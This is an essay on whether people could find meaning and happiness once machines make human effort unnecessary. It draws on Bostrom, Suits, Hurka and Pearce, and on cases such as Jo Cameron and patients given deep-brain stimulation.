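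James soon distrusted this reaction. From the train he saw a man working on the edge of a high iron building, and realised that he had been looking for heroism in books while ignoring the labourers who showed it every day. But he did not think toil alone made a life significant. He quoted Walter Wyckoff, who took a job as an unskilled labourer and found that his workmates felt no pride in the work and longed for the signal to stop. James concluded that a life is significant when someone pursues an ideal that is new to them with courage and endurance. He thought people would always have the chance to do this, however society changed.

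This formula does not require necessity. Wyckoff's workmates had to work or go hungry, but he was there by choice, partly to prove that he could do it. Yet James singles out Wyckoff for "exceptional esteem". The example is not a pure case of chosen difficulty, though, because Wyckoff also wanted to understand people who had no choice.

James was also judging as a spectator, asking what makes a life deserve an outsider's admiration and treating inner joy as a private matter. The people who spent their summers at Chautauqua may have enjoyed them very much.

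### What would stop being necessary

Chautauqua still needed cooks and teachers, but in *Deep Utopia* Bostrom considers worlds where nobody's work is needed. According to Hammerton, Bostrom separates two problems: *shallow redundancy*, where machines do all the jobs, and *deep redundancy*, where machines are better than people at achieving almost anything, including what people now do for their own benefit. On his page for the book, Bostrom calls the second condition "post-instrumental" because human effort isn't needed for any practical purpose.

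A world without jobs would still have gyms, because people would have to exercise to get fit. In a post-instrumental world, tiny robots could condition people's muscles while they slept, and machines could edit a new language into their brains. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* adds shopping and parenting to the activities at risk, since an artificial nanny might bring up a child better than the parents.

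| Activity | If machines do all the jobs | If no practical purpose needs human effort | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working for pay | Ends | Ends | Employers pay for the result, which machines produce more cheaply |
| Exercising or studying | Continues | Continues only for people who enjoy it | Machines can supply the fitness or knowledge |
| Shopping | Continues | Continues only as a pastime | A machine could choose better |
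| Raising a child | Continues | Continues if parents or children value doing it together | A machine might do the practical part better |
| Listening to music | Continues | Continues | Nobody can enjoy it on someone else's behalf |
| Playing chess | Continues | Continues | The rules exclude help |
| Keeping a promise to visit | Continues | Continues | The promise specifies who will come |

An activity survives deep redundancy if part of what people want is to do it themselves. Abundant goods and health care alone would bring only shallow redundancy, so people in a world of plenty might still have to exercise, study and raise their own children.

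Bostrom considers the loss of jobs the easier problem. Bayesian Investor reports his point that retirement and the absence of child labour are both forms of unemployment, yet hardly anyone thinks of them as failures. He proposes a culture that would teach people to take hobbies, art, sport and conversation seriously. He worries more about deep redundancy. In *The path to utopia* (2024), a Clearer Thinking podcast interview, he compares practical necessities to an insect's outer skeleton, which holds its soft parts in shape, and asks whether people without such necessities would become "contented pleasure blobs".

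He thinks pleasure might turn out to matter most, and he would add the appreciation of beauty and truth. For people who also want something to do, he suggests *artificial purpose*. They could set themselves an arbitrary goal and rule out the shortcuts, as golfers do when they hit a ball towards a hole with a club instead of carrying it there.

### A utopia of games

The philosopher Bernard Suits had already built a utopia on this idea in *The Grasshopper* (1978), which defends Aesop's grasshopper, who played all summer, against the ant, who worked. Suits (2014), a later edition, contains his definition of playing a game as "a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". The Canadian philosopher Thomas Hurka sets out its three parts in *Games and the Good* (Hurka and Tasioulas, 2006):

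- The player has a goal that somebody could reach without playing, such as standing on top of a mountain.
- Rules forbid the most efficient ways of reaching it, such as taking a helicopter.
- The player accepts these rules willingly, because they make the activity possible.

A farmer who harvests by hand because he cannot afford a machine is not playing, since he would gladly use one. Suits writes, in a passage quoted by The Marginalian (2026), that outside games people think it irrational to put needless obstacles in their own way.

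Suits's case for a utopia of games runs roughly as follows:

1. In utopia, people can have any result they want without effort.
2. So whenever they make an effort, they do it for its own sake.
3. To make an effort for its own sake, when an easier way exists, is to play a game.
4. So games would be everyone's main pursuit, and playing them is the highest good.

One of his characters, for example, could order a house by telepathy but builds it by carpentry, because carpentry takes more skill.

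The argument shows at most that striving in utopia would take the form of games. People could also spend their days listening to music or talking to friends, which involves no obstacles. Hurka denies that play is the highest good and thinks many other things are worth as much. The second premise also leaves out cases in which somebody else wants a person to make the effort, as when a daughter wants her father to teach her to swim.

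*Philosophical Disquisitions* (2018), a blog by the Irish philosopher John Danaher, discusses another objection, from a critic named Yorke. Yorke argues that we cannot make sense of a life spent playing the games of utopia because Suits never explains what they would be like. This demand is too strict, since people in 1800 could have understood the idea of inventing new games even though none of them could have described a video game. *Utopia and the meaning of life* takes Suits less literally and reads his utopia as advice to people today to look for challenges worth meeting for their own sake.

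*In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (Danaher, 2019) argues that people should withdraw from work because it is structurally bad and technology is making it worse, and that a more game-like life would help them flourish. The problems with work don't show that people should take up games in particular, so Danaher also needs an account of what is good about games. He borrowed Hurka's in an earlier article published by IEET, an institute for the ethics of technology.

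### Climbing a mountain with a lift

Suppose a woman called Mara decides to climb a mountain, although a machine would carry her to the top if she asked. People already face a similar choice. Scott Alexander points out in his review on Astral Codex Ten that they can hire a helicopter to a summit, and that everyone regards this as cheating.

Hurka argues that difficulty is part of what makes an achievement good. Building a successful business is an achievement and tying a shoelace usually isn't, mainly because building a business is much harder. He also thinks it is good to love an activity for its difficulty, as keen amateurs do.

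He offers a simple scoring model, which he admits is artificial. Each goal a person achieves is worth one unit, plus one more for every other goal they achieved as a means to it. To reach the summit, Mara has to get to a high camp and then climb an ice wall. To reach the camp, she has to get fit and learn to find her way. To climb the wall, she has to learn to use an axe and learn to use ropes. These four preparations score 1 each, the camp and the wall score 3 each, and the summit scores 7, for a total of 17.

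| What happens | Score |
|---|---|
| The machine lifts Mara to the summit | 1 |
| She climbs the ice wall, but a storm turns her back before the summit | 10 |
| The machine lifts her to the camp and she climbs the rest | 11 |
| She climbs the whole way | 17 |

The machine lowers her score only if she uses it. A climb in a world without machines would also score 17.

The ice is just as steep when Mara can stop whenever she likes, and an easy way out could even make the summit harder to reach. Suppose the climb has five miserable moments, and one in five of the remaining climbers gives up at each because they can call the machine with a word. Then 33 per cent reach the top. If giving up meant a long walk down, perhaps only one in twenty would give up each time, and 77 per cent would reach it.

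The machine takes away danger. Alexander particularly likes Bostrom's passing suggestion of zones where machines rescue nobody and people who fall really die. He asks what should happen if someone lying in a crevasse shouts that she regrets her choice. If rescuers come, the danger was never quite real, but if they stay away, she dies for a rule she no longer accepts. By Suits's definition, she stopped playing when she stopped accepting the rules willingly, so nobody could justify leaving her there as part of the game. In any case, most of the value Hurka finds in games does not depend on danger, and adding danger to chess would not make players enjoy it more.

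Alexander also doubts that sport would survive perfect knowledge. If a computer could predict exactly how much someone could lift from their genes and training, a weightlifting contest would hold no surprises. If people could redesign their bodies, they would argue endlessly about which bodies were fair. These objections are stronger against contests than against climbing. Mara's wall would be just as hard to climb if a computer had predicted her success, and she could choose not to look at the prediction.

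Some people lose interest once a machine outdoes them. The South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol lost a match to a computer program in 2016, and told *The New York Times* in 2024 that he could no longer enjoy the game. Others take up a practice because it has become unnecessary. *After Automation, Meaning Shines Brighter* (Levenstrong, 2026) gives the example of the Camino de Santiago, an old pilgrimage route through Spain. Fewer than a thousand people completed it in 1985, long after trains and cars had made the walk pointless as transport. Several hundred thousand people, most of whom flew to the start, walked it in 2025.

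Levenstrong thinks walking the Camino can mean more now because people choose it. But many practices that machines made unnecessary never came back, and most pilgrims return after a few weeks to lives with plenty of necessity. The Camino is good evidence that people enjoy chosen hardship for a month, but much weaker evidence that they would enjoy a lifetime of it.

### Whether the result has to matter

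Standing on a mountain is worth little in itself, so the value of Mara's climb lies almost entirely in how she does it. Hurka argues that this makes it a lesser achievement than an equally difficult one with a good result. He thinks we should admire the chess champion Garry Kasparov, but not as much as Nelson Mandela. If pressing a button cured every disease, people could still practise medicine as a game, but they would not be curing anyone who would otherwise have stayed ill. Hurka concludes that Suits's utopia would lack something valuable.

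The extra value of a useful achievement depends on there being something bad to put right. A surgeon who cures a woman's back pain achieves more than a chess player partly because the woman was suffering, and nobody would keep her in pain to give the surgeon a purpose. Hurka compares this with the philosopher G. E. Moore's observation that the best possible world would contain no real pain, and so could contain no compassion for it. Hurka accepts that utopia could be better on balance even without useful achievements.

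Discovery may be harder to replace than usefulness. The philosopher Harvey Lederman recalls in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life* that he grew up thinking that discovery was one way for a life to go well. He admired Roald Amundsen and Robert Falcon Scott, who reached the South Pole a month apart in 1911 and 1912, but saw them as the last of their kind. Someone who chooses to ski to the pole today can't be the first to reach it. If machines make every important discovery, people could still work out a proof for themselves, much as Mara climbs for herself, but they would know that the answer already existed.

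A version of Lederman's essay in *Life & Letters* (2026) considers a reassuring comparison from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei suggests that hunter-gatherers might have imagined that life without hunting would be meaningless, yet we do not find our own lives meaningless. But people who gave up hunting took up farming and other necessary work, so the comparison shows that people can exchange one necessity for another, not that they can do without any.

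The worry about worthless results matters less if achievement is not the main point of games. In his reply to Hurka, John Tasioulas argues that play is the primary good in games, and *Games and the Good Life* defends a view that includes both play and achievement. C. Thi Nguyen, whose work Hurka (2022) reviews, emphasises the beauty people can find in their own actions, such as the grace of a well-made move. On these views, a family playing charades badly is doing something worthwhile, and Mara might climb because she likes the way she moves on ice.

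### Purposes that come from other people

A game gives Mara something to do, but it does not make anybody need her. Even a goalkeeper whose team depends on her knows that the team exists only to play the game. The studies of work discussed earlier suggest that feeling valuable to others matters a great deal, so games could leave a serious gap.

Bostrom thinks other people's wishes could partly replace necessity. Suppose Mara's brother wants her to climb a mountain herself, and she cares about what he wants. She then has a reason to climb, and no machine could fulfill his wish for her. Alexander describes an extreme version, which he finds "a little gimmicky". To give Mara a purpose, someone pledges to be sad unless she climbs, and even alters their own brain to keep the pledge. Helping her gives that person a purpose too.

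We can tell contrived purposes from real ones by asking whether the other person would still want the same thing if Mara already had plenty to do. Whoever made the pledge would gladly drop it, because they only wanted to keep her occupied. But if Mara's grandmother had asked Mara to carry her ashes to the summit on foot, that wish would not depend on whether Mara needed something to do. Alexander gives a similar example of a hard-working grandmother who wanted her descendants to remember her.

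By this test, many ordinary purposes are real even though they meet no practical need. A friend who asks Mara to speak at his wedding wants to hear what she thinks of him, and would be disappointed to learn that a machine had written the speech, however good it was. Some traditions also require people to take part themselves, so a family that sent robots to sing at its winter festival would not be keeping up the custom. A rival who has spent years trying to climb faster than Mara wants to beat her in particular, though only one of them can win.

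Promises help with the worry that people can quit a chosen difficulty whenever they like. If Mara freely promises to climb with a friend, she is no longer free to drop out merely because she is tired, which makes the climb somewhat more like a necessary one. If she breaks the promise, she lets down someone who was counting on her, and a machine can't make up for that by lifting them both to the top.

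Caring for people is a less secure source of purpose. A child who loves her father would not want to exchange him for a more skilful nanny, and most people would not exchange an old friend for a wittier stranger. But a child whom a machine raised from birth might love the machine. Bostrom expects artificial companions to become very compelling to some people. His interviewer, Spencer Greenberg, mentions a friend who still prefers to discuss her problems with him but says some of her friends would rather talk to an AI. Personal ties can therefore give people purposes in a post-instrumental world only as long as people keep forming them with each other.

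Some philosophers would rather rely on such ties than on games. The abstract of one critique of Danaher, quoted in Ethical Psychology, agrees with him that automation would leave a gap where achievement used to be, but rejects game-like virtual worlds as a way to fill it. It proposes various kinds of social work, along with more passive ways of relating to meaningful things. Hammerton explains that on the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, a meaningful life has to produce something of value, which seems impossible if all human effort is redundant. Bostrom, who also makes room for passive ways of finding meaning, replies that it may be enough to love and appreciate what is good, but Hammerton objects that he does not defend this view against its rivals.

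Bostrom may not need to win that argument. If Mara carries out her grandmother's wish or gives a speech that delights her friend, she produces something of value that no machine could have produced in her place. So even on Metz's theory, her life could have some meaning. The difficulty is that such tasks would fill much less of her life than a forty-year career, since a wedding speech takes only an evening. But if a few hours of work a week bring much of the benefit of a full-time job, as the British figures suggest, a few real obligations might bring much of it too.

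### People who fear becoming unnecessary

In *Meaning after an AI eucatastrophe* (Chapman, 2026), the writer David Chapman expects little meaning to disappear even if machines do everything better. A *eucatastrophe* is a sudden turn of events that averts a disaster. He argues that what people find meaningful changes all the time, and new meanings replace the old. He thinks work is meaningful only for a minority, and that most people could have its social pleasures without its tedium, in something like a much improved village. He also welcomes the possibility of having less to hope for, because he believes hope distracts people from the life they already have.

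Chapman may be right that most tasks are dull, but people can value having a job without valuing what they do in it. The Rohingya refugees' job was repetitive, but it improved their mental health more than cash did. An improved village would have to give people some standing as well as company. Close-knit communities can be unkind to anyone who stands out, as the Boston families that Gans lived among show.

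Ruxandra Teslo takes the loss much more seriously. In *Curing cancer won't redeem AI* (Teslo, 2026), she argues that people who fear AI fear losing their agency and purpose, and that AI's defenders miss the point when they promise cures. She cites an Anthropic survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, in which 64 per cent worried that people would lose their jobs to AI, the most common fear in every state. In other polls, Americans strongly preferred new well-paid jobs to direct government payments. She concludes that the promise of curing disease is not worth accepting if it means making most people permanently superfluous.

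The polls show that Americans want jobs in a society where jobs bring income and respect. They are weaker evidence of what people would want if nobody had a job, since people are poor at predicting how they will feel in very different circumstances. Teslo is right that curing a man's cancer would not give him a role in life, but it doesn't follow that the cure is worth less to him. Most people who lack purpose would still rather be healthy than ill, and they can do more to find a purpose if they are well. Her conclusion applies only if the cures can't be had without the loss of purpose, and she leaves open whether they can.

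Chapman and Teslo are partly addressing different concerns, because he is thinking mainly of what people do all day and she of their place in society. Games answer his concern better than hers. Mara can fill her weeks with climbing, and her friends can give her reasons to climb, but none of this gives her any control over the machines that feed her and could lift her off the mountain. If she has no say in how her society works, she has agency only in her spare time.

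Alexander suggests politics as another source of meaning, one that Bostrom barely discusses. People would still have to decide, for example, whether to allow climbing zones where nobody would be rescued. A machine could calculate how many climbers would die there, but the decision also depends on how much risk people want to let one another take. If people kept such decisions for themselves, they would keep some of the agency Teslo fears they will lose, and they would have some work that was neither a game nor a favour to a friend.

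## Raising the baseline itself

Games, promises and politics could fill people's time in a world of plenty, but someone who was gloomy by temperament would probably stay gloomy. The British philosopher David Pearce wants to change people's temperaments. In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), he proposes ending suffering in all sentient life, first with better mood-lifting drugs and later by rewriting genes. People's feelings would still rise and fall with events, but only between degrees of well-being, which he calls "gradients of bliss". Someone who failed an exam would feel less wonderful than someone who passed, but neither would feel bad.

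Pearce thinks social reform cannot raise the hedonic baseline, because feedback in the nervous system would leave most people periodically bored, depressed or anxious even in a new Garden of Eden. He overstates how fully people adapt to their circumstances, since unemployment and disability can lower life satisfaction for years. But twin studies suggest that genes explain a good part of the lasting differences in well-being, and abundance would not change anyone's genes.

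Pearce would keep the hedonic treadmill but raise its baseline, so that people's happiness would still vary, but around a higher level. In *Social Media Unsorted Postings* (Pearce, 2025), he writes that the enemy of learning is "uniform and unvarying happiness", and that even extreme happiness would do no harm if it varied. Rats with electrodes in the brain's reward system will press a lever to stimulate themselves for days, choosing this over food and sleep. Pearce would let people choose a life of constant bliss like that, but he doesn't recommend it.

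People can behave like the rats. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* describes a 1986 report on a woman who had an electrode in her brain to relieve chronic pain and a control for adjusting the current. She found the stimulation erotic and spent whole days pressing the button. She lost interest in her family, often neglected to wash, and developed an open sore on the finger she used. But she and the rats got their pleasure only by pressing a button. If a gene made people feel better whatever they did, it would not drive them to repeat any single action in this way. These cases are a stronger argument against giving people a button than against raising the baseline.

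### Whether people would still care what they chose

Pearce argues that happier people would be more motivated. Extra activity of dopamine, one of the brain's chemical messengers, tends to make people find more things worth doing. People in a euphoric manic state are energetic, but they may also stop sleeping, spend recklessly and overestimate themselves. Energy doesn't guarantee that people choose well, because they also have to feel the difference between better and worse options.

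The fruit gatherer in Rayo and Becker's model shows what could go wrong. Her two trees yield an average of 10 and 9 fruit a day, and she cannot feel a difference in expected happiness smaller than 0.05. The table shows what happens if someone alters the range of her feelings, which originally runs from 0 to 1. The last column gives the smallest difference in average yield that she could still feel, assuming the step is halfway between the two yields.

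| Range of feelings | Expected happiness, better tree | Expected happiness, worse tree | Difference | Smallest difference in yield she can feel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.13 fruit |
| Squeezed to 0.8 to 1 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.077 | 0.64 fruit |
| Squeezed to 0.9 to 1 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.038 | 1.35 fruit |
| Moved up to 0.8 to 1.8 | 1.49 | 1.11 | 0.38 | 0.13 fruit |

If her feelings are squeezed into the range from 0.8 to 1, she is always happy and still picks the better tree. If they are squeezed between 0.9 and 1, she can no longer tell the trees apart and picks at random. This happens once her range is narrower than about 13 per cent of its original width. She loses finer distinctions sooner, so between 0.8 and 1 she could not tell a tree that yields 10 fruit from one that yields 9.5, which she could do easily before. If the whole range moves up without narrowing,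 she can tell trees apart as well as she did before.

Pearce wants to raise the range and widen it. In his example, the present range is −10 to +10 and the future one is +70 to +100, so the difference between the two trees would grow from 7.7 to 11.5. This assumes that people at +90 could feel differences as small as those they feel now. If pleasure follows Weber's law, the smallest difference they could feel would be larger. Suppose the gatherer notices only differences of at least 5 per cent, and her range moves up from 0–1 to 10–11. The trees still differ by 0.38, but that is now less than 4 per cent of what she feels, so she picks at random.

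Biology may not allow such a large shift. If pleasure has a fixed upper limit, as Rayo and Becker assume, raising the floor narrows the range of feeling. Pearce's shift would need a higher ceiling, and he admits that today's neurochemistry could not sustain the happiness he envisions. A smaller shift might be possible with today's biology, because some people already live at the level others would have to reach.

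Another possibility is to cut off the bottom of the range and leave the rest alone. The best-known human case looks most like this. If nothing could feel worse than −2 on a scale from −10 to +10, choosing between +3 and +5 would be as easy as before. But a scald that used to feel like −4 and a deep burn that used to feel like −8 would both feel like −2.

### Jo Cameron

Jo Cameron, a retired teacher in Scotland, came to doctors' attention at 66, when she needed nothing stronger than paracetamol after a hand operation that usually hurts badly. Habib, Okorokov and colleagues (2019) describe her history in *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient with high anandamide*. She had broken a wrist without pain, and often noticed burns only when she smelled her own flesh. Chilli peppers gave her a "pleasant glow". She also scored as low as possible on questionnaires about anxiety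 and depression, and said she never panicked, even in a recent road accident. But she often forgot words in mid-sentence, and arthritis had badly damaged one of her hips before a surgeon replaced it. Smithsonian Magazine reports that she had the hip X-rayed because it sometimes gave way.

Cameron has a common variant that weakens the gene for FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, which acts on the same receptors as cannabis. She is also missing a stretch of DNA close by, in a gene called *FAAH-OUT*. Her blood contained 70 per cent more anandamide than the average of four other people. Her son, who shares the deletion but not the common variant, feels less pain than most people but more than she does.

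In *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity*, Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues (2023) cut the same stretch of DNA out of human cells in the laboratory, and the activity of the FAAH gene fell by about half. This is good evidence that the mutation reduces FAAH. The evidence linking it to her mood is weaker, because more than a thousand genes were altered in her skin cells, and researchers could probably find one among them to fit almost any temperament. Compared with the cells of four other women, 797 genes were at least twice as active and 348 were at most half as active. One of the more active genes, *BDNF*, affects mood, but the team had not checked whether it was also more active in her other tissues.

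There is also second-hand evidence that Cameron's two mutations are not enough on their own to cause her condition. Astral Codex Ten's *Profile* of a group inspired by her case reports that somebody searched the UK Biobank, a large health database, and found a few other people with both mutations, none of whom was unusually resistant to pain.

Drugs that block FAAH have also disappointed. Mikaeili and colleagues note that none has reached the clinic, and one failed to relieve knee arthritis. In a 2016 trial of another, one person died and five others went to hospital, though later research attributed this to the drug's effects on other parts of the body's chemistry. *The efficacy of elevating anandamide via inhibition of fatty acid amide hydrolase* (2025) describes a Swedish trial in which people with post-traumatic stress disorder took a FAAH blocker or a placebo for 12 weeks, along with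 online therapy. The drug worked no better than the placebo, according to *Functional neuroimaging of fatty acid amide hydrolase inhibition in posttraumatic stress disorder* (2026).

The common variant may not do much for mood by itself. In *FAAH rs324420 Polymorphism in People With Opioid and Methamphetamine Use Disorders* (2026), carriers were not significantly less anxious or depressed than non-carriers. Taking a drug for twelve weeks doesn't closely reproduce the effects of a lifelong mutation. *Enhancing anandamide signalling through fatty acid amide hydrolase inhibition* (2026) lists blockers still in trials, but so far nobody has given another person Cameron's temperament.

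Her life does disprove the claim that nobody can live well without severe pain or anxiety. Astral Codex Ten describes a kind and patient teacher of difficult pupils who has married twice, gets on well with her children, goes to protests and cries at sad films. However, one life cannot show how often such lives go well. Most children who feel no pain at all die young, and a magazine would not have profiled a girl who died of a burn she hadn't noticed.

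We also can't tell from her case how much of her cheerfulness comes from the mutations, a question that *The Woman without Pain* (2020) says her own researchers were asking. Her case is also weak evidence on whether anyone can raise the top of the range. A score of zero on an anxiety questionnaire means that someone has no symptoms, not that they feel great joy. An extract from Ariel Levy's profile of her, in *A world without pain*, says she has never felt extreme rage, dread, grief or fear, but it doesn't say that her best days are better than other people's.

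### Cheerful people, and a patient who asked for more

Pearce relies more on "hyperthymic" people, who have an unusually high baseline without being manic. Their example suggests that people can have a high baseline and still lead active lives. But the definition leaves out people whose high mood was wrecking their lives, because doctors would diagnose them with mania. To learn how safe high moods are, researchers would have to follow everyone who had them, including those who became ill.

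Pearce also describes tuberculosis patients in the early 1950s who took the drug iproniazid. After a few weeks many felt exceptionally happy, though most had not been depressed before, and they did not need increasing doses to stay happy. Pearce denies that they were merely glad to be getting better. To check this, doctors would have had to compare them with patients who recovered without the drug.

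Brain stimulation gives more direct evidence that a machine can change how happy a person feels. Nautilus describes a 33-year-old German man who had electrodes in his brain's reward system to treat severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. After a battery change, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried different voltages and asked him to rate his happiness and anxiety from 1 to 10.

| Voltage | Happiness | Anxiety |
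|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | None |
| 5 | "Fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

They settled on 3 volts, which left him feeling roughly normal. The next day he asked Synofzik to raise the voltage so that he could be a "little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, partly because he thought people's moods should have room to move in both directions. The man later stopped coming to check-ups. Synofzik and two colleagues published the case in 2012.

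At 4 volts the man had reached the top of the scale, so he could not have reported that good news made him any happier. This is an extreme case of the squeezed range that Synofzik reasonably worried about. But the man had asked only for a little more than normal, which might have left plenty of room for his ratings to rise. His ratings also cover only one session, so they cannot show whether he would have got used to 4 volts or how he would have lived at that level.

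### Missing warnings and tolerating bad conditions

Cameron's burns and ruined hip are evidence that people can lose useful warnings along with pain. Pearce would replace pain with gradients of bliss or with artificial sensors. An Astral Codex Ten commenter with an agonising shoulder doubted that this would work, because he expected that without pain he would forget the injury and move his shoulder. Another commenter suggested reducing pain instead of eliminating it, so that an 8 out of 10 became a 4.

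Reducing pain is the more promising idea, and plenty would make it safer. In the earlier smoke-detector example, pain was worth having when the daily risk of further injury was above 1 per cent. If good medicine made that injury a tenth as harmful, the threshold would rise to 10 per cent. People with excellent doctors could therefore manage with less pain than their ancestors. They would still need some, because a surgeon cannot repair a damaged hip if nobody knows about the damage.

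A happy person might also put up with things that ought to change. In Dubey and colleagues' simulations, the agent that was satisfied everywhere never looked for food. Pearce replies that people would still feel better in good conditions than in bad ones, and would act on the difference. This holds only if their expectations of things they have not tried also rise. Suppose a man's dull job now feels like +80, but he still imagines that a new one would feel like +5. He will stay where he is, even if the new job would feel like +90.

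Cameron's protests suggest that cheerful people can still object to how others run things. But the people in charge might have less reason to improve bad conditions if nobody minded them. The Far Out Initiative, the group profiled in Astral Codex Ten, plans to edit genes so that farm animals suffer less, and thinks farmers would welcome the good publicity. Its members say that nobody should use this to excuse mistreatment. A hen that will spend her life in a cage anyway is clearly better off suffering less. But a government that could do the same for its citizens could cheaply reduce their suffering instead of repairing their housing.

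### Whether happiness should fit what happens

Cameron's first husband, who had bipolar disorder, killed himself. She thought about the state he had been in and wondered whether his death was for the best. She was back at work the day after the funeral. She told Levy that she wasn't being cold, and that people have to help those they still can. Many people would still feel that something was missing. The New Atlantis' *Arcs of Life* argues that the bereaved suffer in proportion to the joy of their love, and that trying to eliminate suffering altogether is futile.

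Pearce could answer that people would still grieve, because their mood would fall after a loss. A widow who dropped from +95 to +72 would know that she had lost something enormous, and on his scale that drop is larger than the whole range of feeling people have today. That might be enough if the purpose of grief is to make her recognize the loss and think about her husband. But someone who thinks his death ought to feel bad to her will say that +72 is the wrong feeling, however large the drop.

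I find no way to settle this with evidence, but the objection applies only to feelings that are about something, such as grief, guilt or indignation. A depressed man whose misery is about nothing in particular could feel better without failing to respond to the world. The objection also allows grief to be shorter and milder than it is now. A woman may reasonably refuse a change that would stop her mourning the people she loves, as she might refuse to become like Peer with his table legs, and still accept one that spared her years of despair.

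### Who would set the level

Pearce writes that all babies should be "designer babies", and that a future society might outlaw deliberately re-creating today's ordinary moods because it would consider doing so cruel. Such a law would force people to be happy in the approved way. Even without a law, parents might feel they had to alter a child if every other child in the class was cheerful, and friends might start treating ordinary sadness as an illness.

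His defence is that every child is already an untested genetic experiment that nobody consented to. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks leaving genes alone is neutral, but it doesn't show that parents or governments should have the power to set a child's moods for life. Renstrom (2018), in *It's the End of the World as We Know It*, adds that the project would cost trillions and that only the wealthy could buy the treatments. Abundant health care would remove that objection, but the treatments could arrive before health care becomes abundant.

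Adults can at least say what they want, though the treatment may influence what they say. Schermer's *Health, Happiness and Human Enhancement* (2011) discusses a young Dutch patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Stimulation left her symptoms unchanged but made her very happy, and she asked her psychiatrist, Damiaan Denys, to leave the settings alone. He switched the device off, saying his job was to relieve her complaints, not to make her happy.

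Schermer doubts that the aims of medicine settle the matter, because some accepted definitions of health include well-being. But she thinks it unlikely that the woman's life had really improved, since feeling good is not the same as doing well. She also questions how far a request made under stimulation is the patient's own. That worry is weaker for the German man, who asked for more happiness while his device was at the level he and Synofzik had agreed was normal. A patient whose device is switched off is not a neutral judge either, since misery also affects what people want.

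Doctors could ask a patient for their preference at several settings, including off, and again after a year, and give most weight to a preference that stays the same at every setting. This works for a device or a drug that people can stop using. Nobody can consult an embryo, and an adult who disliked an inherited change might have no way to undo it, so the case for letting people adjust their own mood is much stronger than the case for setting it before birth. The woman with the sore finger is still a reason to limit how fast and how far people can turn their mood up.

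### Removing only pain and isolation

A more cautious society could leave the baseline alone, cure chronic pain and help isolated people find company. Most of the objections to Pearce would not apply, because people would still be hurt by a hot stove, mourn their dead and dislike bad government. But the remedy for isolation would have to be actual company, because a drug that stopped people minding being alone would raise the same doubts about contentment as Pearce's proposal.

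Relieving pain and loneliness would do nothing for people who are miserable for other reasons. Suppose eight people in a group of ten usually feel +3 and the other two feel −2. One of the two is a woman with chronic pain, who would feel +3 without it. The other is a man who has no pain and plenty of friends, but feels −2 because of his temperament.

| What changes | Average feeling | Lowest feeling |
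|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.0 | −2 |
| Doctors cure the woman's pain | 2.5 | −2 |
| Everyone's baseline rises by 1 | 3.0 | −1 |
| Doctors cure her pain and raise only the man's baseline to +3 | 3.0 | +3 |

In this example, helping the two unhappy people raises the average as much as lifting everyone by a point, and it leaves nobody feeling bad. It also changes one person's baseline instead of ten.

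Some doctors already try something like this. The American neurologist Helen Mayberg, who helped introduce brain stimulation for severe depression, told Nautilus that she brings patients "from minus 10 to 0" and that the rest is up to them. In her view, the treatment removes something painful without adding pleasure. The Swiss psychiatrist Thomas Schläpfer thinks the central problem in depression is an inability to enjoy anything, and he stimulates the reward system instead. If he is right, doctors would have to restore some patients' capacity for pleasure, as well as remove their pain, to bring them up to an ordinary life.

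People who already feel well have less to gain from raising their baseline and more to lose if the treatment goes wrong. They could wait for evidence, gathered over many years from many people using reversible treatments, that happier people still notice injuries, look for something better and grieve. Someone whose lasting misery has no outside cause has a much stronger reason to accept the risk now.
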